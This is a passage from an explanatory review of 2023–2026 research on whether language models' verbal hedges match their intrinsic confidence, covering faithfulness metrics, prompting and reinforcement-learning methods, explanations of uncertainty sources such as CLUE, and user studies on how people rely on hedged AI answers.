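Suppose 19 of the 20 answers support the claim about Obama's job and one contradicts it. Confidence is 19/20, or 0.95. For the year of birth, suppose six answers support 1961, ten contradict it and four don't mention a year. Confidence is (6 + 4 × 0.5)/20, or 0.4. If the judge rates the first claim's decisiveness at 1.0 and the second's at 0.6, then

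faithfulness = 1 − (|1.0 − 0.95| + |0.6 − 0.4|) ÷ 2 = 1 − 0.125 = 0.875

The job claim is almost exactly right, and "possibly" is a little too firm for the year.

The confidence estimate is about 0.5 for any detail that rarely appears in the answers, even one the model would consistently confirm if asked, because each answer that omits the detail counts as 0.5. The 20 answers also came from beam search, which looks for the most likely texts instead of drawing them at random, so they may agree with one another more than the answers a user would get by asking repeatedly.

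### Why average across confidence levels?

A plain average over questions would give too high a score to a model whose intrinsic confidence is nearly always high. Suppose a model never hedges, and its intrinsic confidence is 1 for 90 answers and 0.2 for ten. Its average score is 0.92, although it overstates its confidence in all ten uncertain answers. The researchers therefore sort answers into ten levels of intrinsic confidence, average the scores within each level, and give every level equal weight. A model that never hedges then gets about 0.5 if its answers cover all the levels.

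A model can score well above 0.5 without conveying any information. If it hedges every claim equally, with a decisiveness of 0.5, the gap between decisiveness and confidence is at most 0.5 and averages 0.25 across the confidence levels, so the model scores 0.75. A constant level of decisiveness scores as low as 0.5 only if it expresses complete certainty or complete doubt, although *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.5 as the baseline for random or constant expressions of confidence.

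Their paper does fix a different problem. If a model's confidence never falls below 0.6, the lower confidence levels contain no answers, and researchers have to give those levels an arbitrary score. The revised average instead divides the answers into equal-sized groups and weights each group by the range of confidence it covers. A model that gives every answer the same hedge, set at the middle of its confidence range, still scores at least 0.75.

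### Asking for doubt

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several sizes of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. They used up to 1,000 questions from each of ten sets, covering trivia, science, math, common sense and questions with no answer. Without instructions about doubt, the models' average scores were between 0.36 and 0.54. Many answers contained no hedges, even when the model was very unsure.

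The researchers then added one of four short requests, which asked for doubt directly or stressed, for example, genuine or humanlike expression. This raised scores by up to about 0.2. With the best request for each question set, the models averaged between 0.50 and 0.62, though these averages are slightly inflated because the best request was picked afterwards. No request was best for every model, and in a statistical analysis all four had nearly the same effect.

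The requests got models to hedge more, but there is little sign that they hedged more when they were less certain. Across question sets and prompts, average decisiveness had a statistically significant correlation with average intrinsic confidence for only two of the 16 models.

They also tried 12 strategies more elaborate than the basic request on five models and three sets of knowledge questions. These included worked examples, step-by-step instructions, a second round of revision, personas, promised rewards, metaphors and permission to use filler words. Worked examples with reasoning did best, averaging 0.64 against 0.58 for the basic request. Some strategies lowered some models' scores. For example, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.58 to 0.53 when asked to revise its answer.

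Fact-and-Reflection, a prompt that other researchers designed to improve calibration, seemed to do serious harm. It has a model set out relevant facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence. On four models and four question sets, adding it cut scores from between 0.51 and 0.62 to between 0.17 and 0.29. Liu and colleagues conclude that improving calibration can make hedging less faithful.

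Some of these scores are suspiciously low. If every answer makes one claim and the answers cover all the confidence levels, a model that sounded certain whenever it was unsure, and doubtful whenever it was sure, would still score about 0.25. Lower scores could mean that some confidence levels had no answers and the software counted them as zero. GPT-4o mini's score of exactly 0.00 on one question set, with no special prompt, could have the same cause.

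### Telling a model that it knows itself

*MetaFaith* takes its name from metacognition, which is awareness of one's own thinking. Its prompts tell a model that it has this awareness, or ask it to reflect on its confidence before answering. A later version describes the model as "an agent with high metacognitive sensitivity and excellent self-awareness". GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 20 prompts of each kind, so that the results wouldn't depend on one phrasing.

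The most successful kind of prompt combined the description of self-awareness with examples of hedges. Averaged over the ten question sets, it raised scores by up to 0.24 over the basic request and up to 0.30 over no request. The next table shows how much each part contributed on PopQA, whose questions are often about obscure people and works, with the prompts that GPT-4o wrote.

| Model | Basic request | With hedge examples | With self-awareness | With both |
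| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Hedge examples alone produced roughly half to four-fifths of the gain from combining them with the self-awareness part. "Helpful" therefore seems a fairer description of that part than "crucial", the word Liu and colleagues use.

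A model that hedged everything to the same moderate degree would also score 0.75, the best score in the table. The prompts may not have caused such uniform hedging, but these scores can't rule it out.

Raters preferred answers from metacognitive prompts to answers from the basic request 83% of the time, and they agreed closely with one another. This is weaker evidence that the hedges matched the model's confidence, because readers could prefer more careful-sounding answers even if the hedges were in the wrong places.

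### Does "probably" keep its meaning?

All these scores depend on how certain a hedge sounds to people. A model that used "probably" in an unusual way could still be informative if it used the word consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests this more lenient standard on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 question sets.

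For each hedge, the researchers averaged the model's intrinsic confidence in the sentences containing it. If the average for "probably" was 0.7 on some trivia questions, they could check how well 0.7 predicted the model's confidence when it wrote "probably" in answers to other questions.

These predictions were off by an average of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model, on new questions from the same set, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on questions from other sets. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Difficulty explains part of this, because many models tended to be less confident when using the same hedge on sets where they got more answers wrong. If the buyer learns how confident the model is when it says "probably" about delivery dates, the same may not hold for its answers about prices.

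Models also used different hedges at similar levels of confidence. Within a question set, the standard deviation of the hedges' average confidence was only 8% to 29% of their mean. Most models seemed to rank hedges in a similar order across question sets when "no hedge" was included as an option. Without it, the rank correlation between sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Readers can therefore learn something from whether these models hedge, but much less from which hedge they choose.

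The metacognitive prompt made the hedges even more alike in all four models tested with it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 29% of the mean to 13%. This is consistent with the prompt working partly by making models hedge more evenly, and it suggests that the 0.75 from a constant hedge matters in practice.

### How do newer models do?

Yona and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that state-of-the-art models are far from expressing their uncertainty faithfully, but the evidence they cite is from 2024. Liu and colleagues report more recent scores of 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.66 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.61 for GPT-5, using a metacognitive prompt and the revised average. These are higher than most of the older models scored with a basic request, but lower than the score for a constant hedge. The researchers turned thinking off or kept it to a minimum, so the scores may not apply to the same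 models when they reason at length.

Prompts may improve faithfulness less in reasoning models. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored each step of the chain of thought instead of the claims in the final answer. They tested seven open models on five question sets, and report most results for DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B. The metacognitive prompt made answers more accurate, but its average effect on faithfulness was close to zero.

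That result doesn't show whether the prompt improves the reply the user sees. Intrinsic confidence is also harder to define for a step in a chain of thought, so the researchers estimated it in three ways. The first used the probabilities of the tokens the model was choosing between, and the second added the model's internal activations. For the third, they gave the model the question and the earlier steps, had it continue ten times, and counted how many continuations agreed with the original step.

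These methods gave very different results for the same text. The correlation between a text's decisiveness and the model's confidence was 0.63 with the first method and 0.10 with the third. The first method also divided the raw figure by 8 and capped the result at 1, so its faithfulness scores depend partly on that choice of scale.

The study compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on long reasoning texts. On graduate-level questions, the trained version wrote more self-questioning and corrections, and decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46. But confidence estimated from the model's activations rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. Phrases such as "wait, maybe" may therefore be a style learned from reasoning training rather than a sign of real doubt.

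### Training for faithful hedging

Training a model to hedge faithfully is difficult. Yona and colleagues point out that fixed training examples go out of date. An example that teaches the model to write "I'm not sure" about a fact teaches false doubt if the model has already learned the fact or learns it later. Reinforcement learning can avoid this by remeasuring the model's confidence during training.

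Liu and colleagues did this with small open models, using a method they call reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback.

1. The model answers a question 32 times and gives a confidence number after each sentence.
2. The researchers estimate its intrinsic confidence in each sentence by checking how well the answers agree.
3. Training rewards answers whose numbers match that estimate, along with correct answers, good calibration and the right format.
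4. The model also predicts how well its numbers match its intrinsic confidence. Better predictions earn extra weight for answers that are already more faithful than average.

The extra weight multiplies the faithfulness part of the training signal by

1 + (1 − (predicted match − actual match)<sup>2</sup>)

Suppose 75% of an answer's numbers are within 0.1 of the model's intrinsic confidence. The multiplier is almost 2 if the model predicted 70%, and 1.64 if it predicted 15%. After training, a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, replaces the numbers with suitable hedges.

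The table compares this with other methods, using the revised average over ten question sets.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metacognitive prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on hedged examples | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Metacognitive feedback, as numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Metacognitive feedback, rewritten in words | 0.82 | 0.83 |

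Training with metacognitive feedback clearly beat prompting for both models, and it is the only method here that took both above 0.75. It also raised accuracy from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen, while the prompt lowered accuracy to 28% and 51%.

The researchers write that metacognitive feedback improves on ordinary reinforcement learning by up to 63%. That figure is for Qwen, which did worse with ordinary reinforcement learning than with no training (0.51 against 0.54). The improvement for Llama was 9%.

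They also emphasize that the method works on all ten question sets after training on only one, PopQA, but only the reinforcement learning was limited to PopQA. An earlier stage taught the models the answer format using examples from all ten sets, which included the models' measured confidence in each sentence. The models had therefore already practised the task on every kind of question in the test.

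A high score also doesn't prove that a model detects its own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues warn that models could learn shortcuts, such as hedging whenever a question mentions someone obscure. This would often work, because models tend to be less sure about obscure people, but it would fail for one the model knew well.

### What if the model is consistently wrong?

A model that makes the same mistake every time, like the one that had learned a false claim from conspiracy channels, gets a perfect faithfulness score if it states the mistake without hedging. How much this matters depends on the model. Liu and colleagues report Brier scores for how well intrinsic confidence predicts correct answers, where lower is better. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.26 after metacognitive training, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have got by treating every answer as 50% likely to be right. Even if this model's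 hedges matched its confidence perfectly, they would be a poor guide to the chance that an answer is true. Qwen3-8B did better after training (0.19), as did Gemini 3.1 Pro with the metacognitive prompt (0.15).

To catch a repeated mistake, the buyer has to check a source outside the model.

### What if readers understand hedges differently?

The faithfulness score gives each claim a single value for decisiveness, but readers don't all interpret a hedge the same way. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, measured this in seven languages. GPT-5 mini wrote answers with varying degrees of certainty, and native speakers rated 80 answers per language, giving the lowest and highest confidence each one seemed to express.

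Even a single reader's range was wide, averaging 22 to 29 percentage points depending on the language. The average range was 39% to 61% in English, 47% to 69% in Italian and 34% to 60% in Japanese. Italian and Hindi speakers interpreted the least certain phrases as more confident, while Japanese speakers interpreted the most certain ones as less confident.

Some of these differences may exist because GPT-5 mini wrote stronger hedges in some languages than in others. The samples were also small, with seven to ten people per language. The researchers excluded people who gave very low figures for confident phrases or very high ones for doubtful phrases. This removes careless answers but may also remove people who really do interpret hedges in unusual ways, so the true variation could be larger.

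The researchers then tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They measured calibration, which compares the confidence a model expresses with how often it is correct, rather than with its own uncertainty. Calibration, averaged over several ways of measuring confidence, was significantly better in English than in every other language tested except French. Hedges were better calibrated than percentages, so for a buyer using a small open model, a number may be no more trustworthy than "probably".

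Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, try to allow for differences between readers by treating each hedge as a spread of possible interpretations. Their system estimates how confident an answer sounds, corrects that estimate using the model's past accuracy, and finds hedges with a similar average and spread. Another model then rewrites the answer with those hedges. They report that this improved calibration by up to 58% on questions like those used to set up the system. They also report better "faithfulness", but they use the word to mean agreement with the truth. However, language models rated the hedges, and the study by Terranova and colleagues suggests that a system for real users would need ratings from people, with separate ratings for each language.

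## Does explaining the reasons for doubt help readers?

Even when "probably" is the right word, the buyer can't tell from it what to check. The uncertainty could be about the answer, a step in the explanation, the question, or documents that contradict each other. Suppose the buyer has now supplied quotes from both companies, a brochure from B and a log of past orders. The model could express uncertainty in any of these ways.

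| Source of doubt | Possible wording | What the buyer can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The answer | "B will probably deliver on time." | Have a backup plan |
| A step | "B's quote is lower, but I'm not sure it includes shipping." | Ask B about shipping |
| The question | "If 'best' means cheapest, choose A. If it means most punctual, choose B." | Say which matters more |
| The evidence | "B's brochure claims 98% punctuality, but four of your last ten orders were late." | Find out why they were late |

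A hedge on the answer doesn't tell the buyer what to check, but each of the other replies does. However, a stated reason for doubt can be as unfaithful as a stated reason for a choice. The model might give the brochure as its reason for doubt when it would have been just as unsure without it.

### Asking for confidence in each step

The obvious way to find a doubtful step is to ask the model how sure it is of each one. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2023) tested this with InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on math problems and common-sense questions. In one example, the model had to work out how many peaches Steven has if Jake has 17, which is 11 fewer than Steven. It gave 100% confidence for each of its three steps and for the answer.

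The models' confidence scores were high on all five sets of questions. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) reports that they averaged 94% and stayed near the maximum however good the explanation was. These models are old, but newer ones also tend to report high confidence in their answers, so there is little reason to expect better scores from them for individual steps.

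Tanneru and colleagues also tested an alternative that doesn't rely on what the model says about itself. They got several explanations for each question, either by rewording the question or by increasing the randomness of the output, and measured how well the steps in those explanations matched. A step counts as matched if a separate language model judges that some step in the other explanation has the same meaning.

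agreement = (matched steps in the first explanation + matched steps in the second) ÷ total steps in both

Suppose one explanation has two steps, that B is cheaper and that B is more punctual. Another has three steps, that B is cheaper, has a better warranty and answers emails faster. Only the step about price matches, so each explanation has one matched step and agreement is (1 + 1) ÷ (2 + 3), or 0.4.

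Explanations agreed more when the model's answer was correct. The researchers also report that explanations with higher agreement were more faithful, but the way they measured faithfulness weakens this evidence. For explanations that ranked the words in a question by importance, they replaced important words with synonyms and checked whether the ranking stayed the same. This is very similar to rewording the question and checking for agreement, so the two scores would probably rise together even if neither measured what drove the answer.

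### Comparing how the steps connect

Two explanations can contain similar steps but connect them differently. In *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations*, Da, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare both the steps and their connections, a method they call reasoning topology.

1. The model lists the smaller questions it needs to answer.
2. It answers each one separately.
3. Following worked examples, it arranges the results in a graph. The points are the original question, the intermediate answers and the conclusion, and the links are the smaller questions that lead from one point to the next.
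4. The researchers repeat this and measure how much they would have to change one graph to turn it into another, taking into account the meaning of the text at each point and link.

If the graphs differ a lot, the explanation is uncertain, even if they all end in the same answer. For the supplier question, one graph might go from price to total cost to B, and another from late deliveries to lost sales to B. A buyer who read only one explanation wouldn't know that the model could just as easily have written the other. The researchers also use the graphs to look for redundant steps.

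Variation in a model's reasons doesn't always indicate doubt, though. If B really is both cheaper and more punctual, a model might mention a different advantage each time without being uncertain about B. A model can also repeat the same false reason every time, so agreement doesn't guarantee that a reason is true. The graph also comes from a special series of prompts, so it may not match the explanation the model would have written for an ordinary request.

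### Doubt caused by the question

Replies can also vary because the prompt leaves too much open. In *Prompting the Unknown*, Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2026) identify four sources of variation: an underspecified prompt, the quality of the model, variability in the task itself, and different ways of saying the same thing. They prove, within their mathematical model of prompts and responses, that uncertainty falls as the prompt gives more task-relevant information or as the language model improves. Their experiments support this.

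The buyer can use this to find out whether the wording of the question is causing the doubt. If "Which supplier is best?" produces a mix of A and B over ten conversations, they can add "I care most about punctuality" and try ten more. If nearly all the new replies agree, much of the doubt came from the word "best". If they still vary, the buyer should look for the cause in the evidence or the model.

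More uniform replies aren't necessarily better. In the earlier example, the buyer's remark about liking B made the model's choice more predictable but contained no information about A.

### Tracing doubt to conflicting passages

When the documents disagree, the most useful explanation would identify the conflicting sentences. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLUE, a system designed to do this. (The paper appeared at ACL, a major language technology conference, in July 2026, and is reprinted in Sun's thesis.) The model takes a claim and two pieces of evidence, then classifies the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or doing neither.

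CLUE first measures the model's uncertainty from the probabilities it gives these three verdicts:

uncertainty = −(*p*<sub>1</sub> ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + *p*<sub>3</sub> ln *p*<sub>3</sub>)

Probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% give 0.11, while 50%, 40% and 10% give 0.94. The maximum, for three equal probabilities, is 1.10.

CLUE finds the passages behind the uncertainty using the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word draws on the others. It picks the part of the final layer's attention that matters most to the verdict and looks for groups of words strongly linked across two of the texts. Each group yields a pair of phrases, such as one from the claim and one from the evidence. GPT-4o then labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.

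The prompt contains the three most important pairs, their labels and three worked examples. The model must give its verdict and explain how each pair affects its confidence. A second version, CLUE with steering, uses the same prompt but also reduces the model's attention to everything outside the chosen phrases.

The comparison prompt included three worked examples and told the model to find the three most influential pairs of phrases itself, then explain how each pair affected its confidence. A careful user might write a similar prompt, so the results also show how well a model can explain its doubt when given a structured prompt but no information from its internals.

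### Were CLUE's explanations better?

The main test used 600 claims from each of two collections, one about health and one from fact-checking websites. The researchers made 12 versions of the text for each claim by inserting random adjectives and adverbs, then measured how much each inserted word changed the model's uncertainty. Faithful explanations should mention an inserted word more often when it had a large effect. The score is the correlation between the size of a word's effect and whether the explanation mentions it, where 0 means no relationship.

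The next table gives the average score for three models (Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Gemma-2-9B) on both collections. It also gives the score for a small reasoning model (a version of DeepSeek-R1) on the health claims, and people's average rankings of Qwen's explanations (1 is best, 3 is worst).

| Method | Faithfulness, three models | Faithfulness, reasoning model | Rank for helpfulness | Rank for overall quality |
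| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompt | −0.09 | 0.12 | 2.03 | 1.97 |
| CLUE | 0.03 | 0.16 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| CLUE with steering | 0.06 | 0.18 | 1.87 | 1.93 |

With the plain prompt, all three ordinary models tended to mention words that had little effect on their uncertainty. CLUE corrected this, though the correlations were very small. The researchers say that each 0.01 of correlation adds about one percentage point to the chance of mentioning an influential word. That would be roughly right if the explanations mentioned half of the inserted words, but these are random adjectives, which probably come up much less often. If the explanations mention one in 20, a correlation of 0.10 means they mention influential words only about 4 percentage points more often than uninfluential ones.

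A prompt that asks for the sources of doubt may work better on newer models than the main results suggest, which is encouraging for people who can only write prompts. With the plain prompt, the reasoning model scored 0.12, higher than any ordinary model scored with CLUE in the main test. Qwen also scored above zero with the plain prompt (0.08) when it received three pieces of evidence instead of two.

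CLUE's explanations also fit the verdict better. Another language model judged that 61% to 85% of them supported the verdict, compared with 53% to 74% of those from the plain prompt. But even with steering, the explanations mentioned at most 44% of the phrase pairs supplied in the main test.

The human results are much weaker than Sun and colleagues claim. Twelve people each ranked three explanations for ten claims, one from the plain prompt and one from each of the two versions of CLUE. Because two of the three explanations came from CLUE, people choosing at random would have put a CLUE explanation first 67% of the time. The raters did so 73% of the time for helpfulness and 68% for overall quality, which the researchers describe as roughly twice as often as the plain prompt. The raters also hardly agreed about overall quality, with agreement scores between 0.002 and 0.158 on a scale where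 1 is complete agreement.

The researchers also describe a trade-off between the two versions. Steering made explanations more faithful, while people ranked the version without steering slightly higher for overall quality. But the gap in rank is less than 0.02, and the steered version did better on helpfulness. There could still be a real trade-off, because some of the phrases CLUE finds are awkward fragments, and forcing a model to stick closely to them would probably make its explanation harder to read. When the researchers checked 150 pairs, 35 contained an incomplete or unclear phrase, such as "D" instead of "vitamin D".

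CLUE needs access to a model's internals, so the buyer can't run it in a chat window. They could instead paste the conflicting sentences from the brochure and the order log into the prompt and ask the model how each one affects its confidence. None of the studies covered here tested this, but it would at least use whole sentences rather than fragments.

### Do people act on hedges?

A simple hedge can change what readers do even if it gives no reason. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, had people play a trivia game about obscure capital cities with an imaginary AI called Marvin. Players saw the start of Marvin's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They relied on confident openings such as "I'm certain it's" nearly 90% of the time, and did the same for plain statements such as "The answer is". When Marvin's answer opened with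 a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. Readers therefore take an answer without hedges as confident, whether or not the model is.

In the next experiments, players saw Marvin's full answers and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. When Marvin hedged only its wrong answers, players made the right choice 97% of the time. These players had little knowledge of their own to rely on, so the hedges clearly improved their decisions.

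Marvin's misplaced confidence hurt players' choices even after it stopped. In one group, Marvin was confident about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Players chose correctly 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% in the remaining 30, although by then Marvin was always confident when right and hedged when wrong. In another group, Marvin instead hedged five correct answers in the early rounds, and players chose correctly 98% of the time in the later ones. The groups had only 25 people each, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, so the exact figures may not hold for ordinary users.

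Readers may not like hedges that help them. Zhou and colleagues found that in human ratings used to train models, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. A reward model, a program trained on such ratings to score a model's replies, gave plain answers about capitals an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. Readers asked which reply they prefer could therefore choose the one that leads to worse decisions.

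Hedges help only if the model puts them in the right places, which Marvin's script guaranteed in the most successful version of the game. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, on a simpler task. Each model received a set of simulated probabilities and chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven others for how certain the prediction was. The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same numbers again, but their phrases often didn't follow the order of the numbers. They did worse at describing certainty than likelihood, and giving them summary figures didn't solve the problem.

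The certainty test may have been too strict. For an event with roughly even odds, the simulated probabilities had a standard deviation of only about 2 to 7 percentage points. A sensible writer might never call such a prediction "completely uncertain", but the scoring penalized models for leaving phrases unused.

### Do reasons for doubt improve decisions?

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), which is also part of Sun's thesis, tested CLUE's explanations on 208 people. Participants saw eight claims, each with an AI verdict and a certainty percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to read two evidence documents, and for each claim they chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, another saw an explanation of its verdict, and a third saw only a sentence repeating the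 verdict and percentage.

| Result | Reasons for doubt | Reasons for the verdict | No explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Rated helpfulness of the explanation, out of 5 | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |
| Opened every evidence document | 55% | 57% | 83% |

People found both kinds of explanation more helpful than none, but they didn't make significantly better decisions with them. The three groups used a right verdict or rejected a wrong one 69.6%, 68.3% and 68.7% of the time. The study was only large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so explaining the doubt could still have had a small one. Similarly, in the earlier result for labeled reasoning steps, people rated the steps as more useful but didn't become better at spotting wrong solutions.

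The explanations of doubt might have had more effect if they had been better written. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. According to CLUE's explanation, the AI was less certain that this was false because the phrase "expended to" in the evidence agreed with "invested in building" in the claim. According to the explanation of the verdict, the claim misrepresented a quotation, whose author had written that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy within three years. One participant who saw explanations of doubt called some of them "very contradictory and confused".

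The percentage seemed to matter more than the explanations. People used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty, although the researchers had balanced the claims so that certainty did not predict whether a verdict was right. With only eight claims, differences between the claims could account for some of this gap.

Participants said they based 67.8% of their decisions on the evidence, more than on any other source, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, cited by Warren and colleagues, listing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, but people clicked on the links only 22% to 28% of the time. Putting the evidence on the same screen probably made it easier to check.

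Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people evaluate the AI. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group without access to the evidence. It does show that people who saw explanations read less of the evidence without making noticeably worse decisions. However, the documents were short, and reading only the explanation would be riskier if it quoted selectively from a long contract.

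The researchers had left out the names of the sources, so some participants judged the evidence by its style, and statistics made it seem more credible. A buyer who asks for the conflicting passages should therefore also ask for the source of each, especially if it contains statistics.
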